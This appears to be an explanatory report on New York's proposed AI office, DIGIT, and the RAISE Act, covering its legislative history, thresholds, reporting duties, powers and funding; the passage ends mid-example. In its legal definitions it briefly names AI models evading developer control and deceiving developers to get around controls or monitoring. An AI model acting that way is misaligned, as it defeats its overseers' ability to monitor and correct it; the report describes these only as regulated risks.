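# New York's AI agenda and its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT)

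## What did Governor Hochul announce, and when?

On January 13, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a state office to oversee artificial intelligence and online safety. She also proposed labels for AI-generated content, limits on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) in elections, rules for companies that trade in personal data, and restrictions on children's use of chatbots. DIGIT is now a unit of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT administers the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), a safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

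Hochul announced the agenda with her State of the State address, the governor's yearly message to the legislature. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), a summary by lawyers at the firm Ogletree Deakins, dates the address to January 13. The agenda is sometimes dated to February 2026 because that summary appeared on February 10. Hochul's office had already described the children's proposals on January 5, MeriTalk SLG reported.

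### What Hochul wrote about the office

Hochul's fullest account of DIGIT takes up two paragraphs of the roughly 160-page policy book that accompanied the speech. In the first, Hochul (2026) reviewed laws that New York had already passed on children's social media, developers of frontier AI models, companion chatbots that encourage self-harm, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and companies' use of AI to set prices. In the second, she proposed DIGIT as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance." It would devise new approaches and ensure "consistent enforcement" while protecting New York's position as a state that invests in new technology. Her stated reason was that the technology was changing fast and the federal government had not acted.

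Hochul's biggest promise for the office is "consistent enforcement." To deliver it, the office would need a role in enforcing more than one law, either by enforcing several itself or by steering the agencies that do. Hochul did not say which role it would have or which laws she meant. The laws in her first paragraph are the most likely candidates, but she listed them as achievements and did not assign them to the office.

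The Ogletree Deakins lawyers give a more definite list. They describe DIGIT's job as coordinating New York's work in this field, and link it to recent state laws on social media and other online safety matters, chatbots, algorithmic pricing and "synthetic performers" (AI-generated people in advertisements). Their reading differs slightly from Hochul's own paragraph, which mentions frontier developers but not synthetic performers.

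Hochul did not say in either paragraph who would lead the office, how many people it would employ or what it would cost. She also did not say whether it could write binding rules, demand documents or fine anyone, or whether other agencies would have to hand over work they already did. The book also omits the office's place in the state government. On the morning of the address, Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported, from information her office had shared, that DIGIT would sit under DFS and enforce a suite of AI regulations. Four weeks later, the Ogletree Deakins lawyers still found no details on structure or authority, and wrote only that DIGIT "appears" to be a watchdog within DFS.

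Hochul's press release for the day, reprinted in Orleans Hub's *Hochul’s ‘State of the State’ seeks more affordable, safer New York* (2026), mentioned the proposed office, a new technology regulator, in one line of an agenda of more than 200 initiatives. She did not mention it in her speech, which lasted about fifty minutes. Rev's transcript, *NY State of the State Address* (2026), does include passages on AI-generated images, chatbots and the electricity that data centers use.

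### The other proposals

The policy book contains four further sets of proposals on AI and personal data.

- AI-generated content would have to carry "provenance data," a record of its origins and creation that Hochul likened to a nutrition label.
- The state would ban deepfakes made without the subject's consent in set periods before an election, and would also ban false information about when and where people vote, who may vote, and whether a given voter is registered.
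- Data brokers, which are companies that collect personal information and sell it, would have to register with the state, and New Yorkers could use a single request to have them delete certain categories of data.
- Social media platforms would have to restrict children's use of built-in AI chatbots, under a wider plan that would also extend age checks to online games, limit messages from strangers, put children on the highest privacy settings by default and give parents control over payments.

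On elections, Hochul was extending an existing law, which required campaigns to disclose their use of AI close to an election but covered only material they produced themselves. Among her examples of the danger were AI-generated calls in 2024 that told thousands of New Hampshire residents to skip a primary. A rule limited to campaigns' own material can easily miss such calls. She was also moving to regulate data brokers, which she said the state had never done. She said the average broker held over 1,000 data points on a single person, and the major companies more than 10,000.

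Hochul's speech described the proposals more loosely than the book did. She promised disclosures on all AI-generated images and videos, and said she wanted to "disable AI chatbots that can cause serious mental health problems" for users under 18. The book refers only to chatbot features integrated into social media, which on its face would not cover stand-alone chatbot apps. She mentioned neither data brokers nor DIGIT in the speech.

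The same book also contains many plans to use and promote AI. Hochul announced a pilot in which state agencies would use AI to process permits, and a plan to bring it into purchasing across more than 1,200 state contracts. She also announced an AI research center at the state university in Binghamton, with a $30 million private gift and $25 million from the university system. Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026), published four days before the address, described her as unusual among governors in trying to combine AI safety rules with a welcome for AI companies. The two sentences on DIGIT's purpose similarly pair enforcement with innovation.

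### How a proposal becomes law in New York

The state constitution requires the governor to send the legislature a message on the state of the state every year. The message has no legal force, so it cannot create a duty, spend money or repeal anything. In her book, Hochul presents the proposals as a "first step," with further policies and funding details to follow in her budget.

A governor can instruct the agencies under her without new legislation, and for actions of this kind Hochul generally wrote that she would "direct" an agency, as when she told the Department of Health to set up a consortium of healthcare and AI experts. New duties on private companies need a statute, so she usually wrote that she would "advance legislation" to impose them. But she wrote that she "will create" DIGIT, which left open whether the office would come by statute, through the budget, or by an order to DFS.

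Hochul sent several of her technology proposals through the budget, one of two routes for legislation. Under article seven of the state constitution, the governor submits budget bills herself, and these bills can change policy as well as allot money. One bill, printed on January 21, opens by amending a 2003 law on motor vehicle fees (New York State Legislature, 2026). Lawmakers then negotiate the package, with a deadline of April 1. The $260 billion budget Hochul released on January 20 included the content labels and the measure on political deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026). It also included the registration of data brokers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers to Face Transparency Rules Under NY Governor’s Plan* (2026).

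The other route is an ordinary bill. A member introduces it, the Senate and the Assembly both pass it, and the governor signs or vetoes it. She cannot rewrite it, so when she accepts a bill's aim but not all its terms, she negotiates changes with the legislature and signs the original text. The legislature then passes a second bill containing the agreed changes. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each new law in New York becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

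The RAISE Act shows how much a chapter amendment can change. Both houses passed the original on June 12, 2025. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She first proposed replacing the whole text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, the law on advanced AI that California had enacted that September. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores, accepted the Californian text as a base and won back some of their terms. One was a 72-hour deadline for telling the state about a serious safety incident, instead of the 15 days that California allows and Hochul had proposed.

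Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but the text she signed did not yet include the agreed revisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment on January 8, 2026, and it became law on March 27, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*.

### An office already promised in December

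The December deal already included an oversight office. On the day of the signing, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quoted a release from Hochul's staff about "a new oversight office within the Department of Financial Services," meant to provide transparency about frontier models. The sponsors said in their release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that fees on developers would pay for the office, which would enforce the law, issue rules and publish a yearly report. Gounardes counted the office among the points on which New York had gone further than California.

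The chapter amendment, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed on January 8, five days before the address, defines "office" as an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent, the department's head, "and is tasked with implementation of this article," meaning the RAISE Act. The definition doesn't name the office or make it responsible for any other law.

The January announcement added a name and a much wider remit to an office that the governor and the legislature had already agreed on. Hochul called DIGIT new and the first of its kind, and did not mention the December office in the passage. The link between the two was DIGIT's placement in DFS, which her staff disclosed to Bloomberg Government. On January 13, a bill was pending for an office to carry out the RAISE Act, but the proposal for a central digital safety body appeared only in the two paragraphs in the book.

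The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) may seem a strange home for either, because its ordinary business is finance. In testimony to the legislature, the department described approving new bank branches in places with too few of them, extending community lending rules to mortgage companies that are not banks, and returning more than $134 million to New Yorkers in restitution. Much of what Hochul wanted from DFS in the rest of her 2026 agenda concerned car and home insurance. For instance, DFS would decide how large a premium increase must be to require an insurer to notify its customers. The department does have long experience supervising large companies, but Hochul gave no reason in January for choosing it.

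The office announced in December would watch the developers of frontier models. The term generally means the most capable AI systems of the day, but the RAISE Act defines it exactly. The act defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad range of data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that much work. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The definition covers a small class of very expensive systems. Most of what Hochul listed under digital safety, from data brokers to children's social media accounts, does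 not depend on how much computing went into a model.

### First reactions

The technology industry's early response was warm. In a statement on the day of the address, Julie Samuels, president of the New York City technology industry group Tech:NYC, called DIGIT "a forward-thinking move" that would provide a "clear, consistent framework" for businesses and residents (Tech:NYC, 2026). Hochul had not yet described the office's powers, so the statement is better evidence of what the industry hoped for than of what it expected to get. Samuels also welcomed the governor's interest in streamlining regulation. A company subject to several digital laws has an obvious reason to prefer a single regulator that interprets them all.

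The Business Council, the statewide employers' association, was more reserved. Its *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) repeated Hochul's description of the office without supporting or opposing it, but praised her for taking up the association's ideas on environmental review. State legislators told Newsday that they wanted to balance the need for regulation against investment and innovation, a statement that took no position on DIGIT itself.

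The Ogletree Deakins lawyers were the most cautious. Besides noting the missing detail on structure and authority, they warned clients that the agenda could bring new compliance obligations for employers, advertisers and technology companies. They also expected many of the proposals to bring New York into conflict with the federal government. The risk they had in mind was preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Congress had not settled on federal standards for frontier AI when Hochul spoke, but a month earlier President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

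## What does the RAISE Act require of AI developers?

Under the December agreement, the office now called DIGIT has one law to carry out, the RAISE Act, which mainly requires disclosure. The biggest developers of frontier models will have to publish how they manage the risk of mass harm, and then follow what they published. All frontier developers will have to report certain serious incidents to the state quickly. The act sets no safety standard that models must meet and doesn't require official approval before a model's release.

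The governing text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). This March 2026 chapter amendment repealed the version Hochul had signed in December and replaced it with a new article of the general business law.

### Two tiers of developer

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations on it. The status therefore begins on the first day of a training run that the company plans to take past the threshold. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Large frontier developers have all the duties of other frontier developers, plus several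 more.

Many companies adapt another firm's model for their own purposes. The total computing behind the adapted model may well exceed 10^26 operations, but the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself used or means to use. A company that uses little computing power to adapt someone else's frontier model therefore stays outside the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* reaches the same conclusion about companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models.

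The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer that sells a service nationwide will find that condition hard to avoid. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI, as is Empire AI, New York's academic computing consortium. The act also excludes government bodies, because its definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations.

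### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk." It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

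- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up across separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate deaths over a year, the total would not meet the definition. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

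The act also lists three exclusions. The first covers information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so information available only from a rival's chatbot does not qualify. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

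A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

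Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the act would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury or another event on the list.

### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles ten matters:

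1. bringing national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
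5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that these processes happen;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

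The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The act specifies which topics a framework must cover, but each company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations. In their findings, the legislators noted that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them give consistent or sufficient information. The act makes the frameworks legally enforceable by allowing the attorney general to sue a large developer that breaks its own.

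That gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights on a similar duty in Illinois, says several AI companies already make commitments too vague to check, such as saying they "may" seek advice from outside experts. New York's sponsors tried to tighten the language. Route Fifty reports that in the December talks they got the words "in detail" added and had developers explain how they "handle" risks, instead of how they "approach" them, as in Hochul's draft. The new verb makes it harder to answer with a statement of philosophy, but a short, noncommittal framework could still cover all ten topics.

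### Reports at release, and rules on what a company may say

Frontier developers of both tiers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must contain the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their framework. A company can put all of this in the "system card" or "model card" that many developers already issue with a new model.

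Releasing a model here means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A company does not have to publish a transparency report on a powerful model that it keeps for its own staff or shares with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. The state would learn about risks from such a model through the framework and the quarterly summaries described below, which only large developers must produce.

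Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation.

Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

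### Incident reports and quarterly summaries

A frontier developer of either tier must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. The report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe briefly and plainly what happened, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more.

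If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This is separate from the report to DIGIT.

DIGIT may accept a federal reporting rule in place of New York's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses this option must declare it to DIGIT and send DIGIT copies of its federal reports when it files them. Breaking the federal rule would then also violate the RAISE Act.

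Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A developer can use a different schedule if DIGIT agrees, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises clients to consider asking for a less frequent one. Both these summaries and incident reports are confidential and exempt from requests under the state's public records law. Large developers must register with DIGIT by filing a disclosure statement, and must pay a share of the cost of administering the act.

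### A company that grows into the law

If a start-up with $90 million in revenue begins a training run in March 2027 and plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer that month. From then on, it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, and it must report critical safety incidents that involve them. It is not certain that these duties cover the new model before the run passes 10^26 operations. The act defines a frontier model by the computing already used to train it, so the company could argue that the partly trained model is not yet one.

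The start-up releases the model in October 2027 and publishes the basic transparency report. It needs no framework, sends no quarterly summaries and does not register.

The company's revenue for 2028 passes $500 million in September and reaches $700 million by December. Its obligations don't change during 2028, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. On January 1, 2029, it becomes a large frontier developer, with no grace period. It must have a framework in place that covers the model it released in 2027, register with DIGIT and start on the quarterly summaries. The fuller transparency report is due only when it next releases a new or substantially modified model. If its revenue for 2029 falls below $500 million, it returns to the lower tier in 2030.

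The company would therefore spend 22 months as a frontier developer before the heavier duties began. The attorney general can seek civil penalties under the act only from large frontier developers, so the company would not face them during that time. But if a technology giant controlled the start-up, the parent's revenue would count, and every duty would apply from the start.

### From the June bill to the March text

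Gounardes introduced the original bill in the Senate on March 27, 2025. It was amended twice in early June (PRIA, *New York S 6953*), before the vote on June 12. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's safeguards to seatbelts and airbags.

The legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until December. A New York governor then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill, veto it or agree on changes with the sponsors, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul's counteroffer, the near-copy of California's SB 53, at first seemed to produce a stalemate. Route Fifty reports that she treated it as her best offer and that the legislators could not accept weakening the bill so much.

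They settled in time for Hochul to sign on December 19. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a longer extract from her approval message, in which the agreed terms included published frameworks with standardized criteria, besides the reporting deadline and the new office. Hochul also mentioned a term that let developers describe the limits of what they knew about an incident if an unaffiliated third party had modified their models. The March text has no such clause, but it does not prevent a developer from explaining those limits in its report.

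PRIA's *New York S 8828* records that the Senate passed the replacement 58 to 1 on January 28, 2026, and the Assembly passed it on March 11. The original June text was to take effect 90 days after signing, which works out to March 19. Hochul signed the replacement, which has a later start date, on March 27, so on paper the original was in force for eight days.

### What changed between the versions

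Legislators removed some of the strictest terms before they voted in June 2025 and removed others in the deal with Hochul. The table compares the New York State Senate's June 3 print, the bill that passed on June 12 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the final law.

| | Print of June 3, 2025 | Passed June 12, 2025 | Signed March 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
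| Main test for the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | No |
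| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |

**Limits on release.** The June bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm," meaning mass casualties or very large losses. It also required appropriate safeguards against such a risk. The ban covered a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so it applied even to some models that would never be released to the public. The attorney general could seek an injunction, a court order to stop. The final law omits the ban and doesn't mention injunctions. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before a release, but lets the developer decide whether to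 proceed.

**Reportable incidents.** The deadline survived the negotiations, but the list of events became much shorter. The June bill would have required a developer to report the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorized use of a model, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. Berman and Oberfield count the shorter list among the industry's successes, since only the more egregious events remained reportable. This change may matter more than the cut in penalties, because a warning is most useful before the harm occurs.

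Changing the test from computing costs to revenue favors companies that raise a lot of money but sell little. Route Fifty notes that many AI developers attract millions or billions in venture capital with little or no revenue, and that the original test would also have covered developers in countries such as China, who tend to earn less. The June bill also covered certain models made by "knowledge distillation", which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final law has no such provision, so a distilled model counts only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. However, the final law broadened coverage by creating the lower tier, whose members must provide incident reports and basic transparency reports regardless of revenue.

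The June 3 version of the bill would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material and publish a redacted copy of the findings. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces the audit requirement and the employee protections back to the bill as introduced. Successive versions of the bill show that the audit requirement was gone by June 9, three days before the vote, so Hochul did not remove it. Some later accounts, including the NYU Stern commentary, mistakenly describe it as something New York passed and then gave up.

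The maximum fine fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, and the $3 million maximum was a compromise. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a small fraction of that for the biggest developers.

The deal broadened one definition by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50, and the final law expressly covers models that evade human control. Companies must therefore write about more risks, but the changes do little to restrict what they may do.

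### The case against the bill, and the complaint about the deal

The strongest argument against the June text was Hochul's objection that it lacked specificity. The bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards, and a developer that misjudged either could be fined up to $10 million. Compliance with these standards is harder to confirm than compliance with a duty to publish a document, because a developer cannot be sure how a court will later judge a risk, particularly when experts disagree about how to measure it. But American courts have long applied reasonableness standards in negligence cases, to products and professions whose dangers nobody could list in advance. Precise rules for frontier models might also have gone out of date quickly.

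Other critics thought the duties were too heavy or that the state was the wrong body to impose them. In an August 21, 2025 statement, Gounardes and Bores said they had repeatedly heard that such safeguards were bad for business or impossible for advanced developers to follow (New York State Senate, 2025). They responded that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had just chosen to adopt the European Union's AI Code of Practice. That is a good reply to the claim of impossibility, at least for written safety plans. It is a weaker reply to a company that will accept a voluntary code but objects to a ban on release backed by fines of up to $30 million.

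After the signing, people who wanted a stronger law criticized it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, wrote that the final text "dials back" the duties after pressure from the technology industry. Berman and Oberfield called the financial stakes modest and thought New York had not gone substantively further than California. The sponsors disagreed. Gounardes told City & State they had passed "the strongest law in the country," and Bores said they had shown that California's SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling.

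Gounardes could fairly argue that the final law compared well with California's, the obvious comparison at the time. But it is considerably weaker than the bill he and Bores got through both houses in June, mainly because it no longer gives the state legal grounds to stop a dangerous release.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The argument continued when Bores ran for Congress in the Democratic primary of June 23, 2026, for the Manhattan seat of the retiring representative Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, made him its main target. According to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), the group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the group's spending would deter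 other lawmakers from trying to regulate the industry.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups that favor stricter AI rules, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

He lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assembly member, who took 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out, so the result was hardly a defeat for the act. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you." He had been the favorite, and a $10 million contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg helped him.

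Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin was an ally of the cause, and it is impossible to tell from a single race what would have happened without the money. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought such spending was partly a message to other politicians. If so, Leading the Future's money could have an effect without deciding the race. Legislators elsewhere who are considering a similar bill now know that it could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and perhaps more in support.

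### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year ahead of the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, define catastrophic risk the same way, and set identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. A large developer can probably write one framework for both states, if it takes care to include the detail New York requires.

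The RAISE Act and California's SB 53 differ mainly in what happens after publication. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's reporting period can also start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas Route Fifty describes California's duty as arising only once an incident has definitely occurred. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register. DIGIT can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, while the Californian agency that oversees SB 53 has no comparably broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York's cap for repeat violations is $3 million.

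California's SB 53 protects employees of the companies it covers who report dangers, but the RAISE Act has no such protection. This may make New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents less effective, because DIGIT depends on companies to report their own incidents. It has few other ways to learn of one that a company conceals, and the most likely source is an employee. Members of the public can report incidents to DIGIT, and employees presumably can too, but the act would not protect them.

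Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law on the same pattern that also requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. (Their summary credits New York with a $100 million computing-cost test and a 100-person harm threshold, both of which come from the superseded June text.)

Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audit as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the 2028 start left time to develop all three, and that the auditor would check only whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether the framework was good. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill. New York requires the same kind of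 framework but leaves it to DIGIT and the attorney general to check whether a company has followed it.

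## What powers does the office have, and who pays for it?

DIGIT's main power under the RAISE Act is to collect information. It receives reports from developers, decides which other authorities see them, keeps a register of the largest companies, and can write rules about what developers must report. It can fine companies only over registration and the yearly charge that funds the office. Other penalties under the act require a lawsuit by the attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately from the governor.

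These powers are in four sections of the March 2026 text printed by the New York State Senate: 1422 on reporting, 1427 on violations, 1428 on registration and 1429 on rules.

### Receiving reports and passing them on

DIGIT must set up a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential one for large developers' quarterly summaries. It must review every incident report from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so an employee or outside researcher has no assurance that anyone will review their report. The text does not define what a review involves or set a time limit for it.

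Each company writes its own quarterly summary of the risks from in-house use, and the act does not entitle DIGIT to see the underlying assessment. The summary need only cover "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that made none in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to send.

DIGIT can pass incident reports and summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. It can take into account how severe the incident was, whether the danger continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. It must consider sending reports to the attorney general where appropriate, but it doesn't have to send them. An incident report may be the first evidence that a company broke its own framework, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty for that. The attorney general can sue without a referral, but would have little evidence without seeing the confidential reports.

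From January 1, 2028, DIGIT must also report every year to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two legislative committees. The report must contain anonymized, combined information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, along with any changes to the act that DIGIT recommends, which can include more powers for the office.

### Making rules

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. It could use them to settle questions left open in the act, such as whether a partly trained model counts as a frontier model.

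The section also says that DIGIT "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. Examples include requiring developers to send their frameworks directly to DIGIT and to give more information after an incident. Because the text says "consider", a company could argue that DIGIT may study a new requirement but not impose it. The better reading seems to be that DIGIT may impose it, since the sentence appears under the heading "Rulemaking authority" and would be pointless if it allowed only study.

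Either way, the additional requirements would concern information. A rule banning the release of dangerous models would be much harder to defend, because the legislature passed such a ban in June 2025 and then removed it. New York's highest court has been strict about agencies setting policy that the legislature has not agreed on. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on restrictions of its own.

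DIGIT must also issue a formal rule to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, so long as its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. If the standard later stops meeting the act's conditions, DIGIT must withdraw its acceptance. The substitution applies only to incident reports, so a developer that used it would still have to meet the act's other requirements.

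### Registration

Section 1428, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces as it now stands in the state code, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give:

- the company's name and every name under which it does business;
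- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its significant owners;
- three contacts, in order of priority, to receive inquiries about the act from DIGIT or other government bodies.

A company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

A developer cannot legally operate without filing a statement, but DIGIT has no stated grounds for turning a company down. A developer that files a complete and truthful statement and pays its share can operate, however risky its models are. DIGIT controls the form, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office," so it can probably ask for more than the listed items, such as a list of each company's frontier models.

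The ownership disclosure rules are much stricter for private companies. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50 percent or more. Most listed companies have no such owner, so a developer that went public would usually have far less to disclose. The text is less clear about a private subsidiary of a listed parent, which fits both descriptions.

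DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, without their contacts. The text does not specify whether the list should include the developers' owners.

### The charge on developers

DFS must charge the large developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, including work such as reviewing incidents and writing rules. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the charge more narrowly, as covering the cost of the disclosure obligations.

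DFS can recover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, which would not cover all the work Hochul described for the office in January. If DIGIT began to oversee children's social media accounts or the use of AI to set prices, the state would have to fund that work from another source.

Hochul requested $21.2 million for DIGIT for the fiscal year that began in April 2026, and the legislature approved $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. The legislature also dropped Hochul's plan to regulate data brokers, which the report lists under DFS, so some of the cut may reflect work that DFS no longer had to do. A year earlier, Hochul proposed $126.6 million for DFS's banking program, about twelve times what DIGIT received, according to *DFS 25 26 Executive*, a table from PEF, a state employees' union.

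"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act doesn't say in proportion to what. DFS does not appear to have published a formula by early December 2026. The choice of formula makes a large difference to smaller companies. Suppose five developers register, with revenues of just over $500 million, $4.5 billion, $15 billion, $30 billion and $50 billion, and DFS recovers a full year's costs of $10.4 million.

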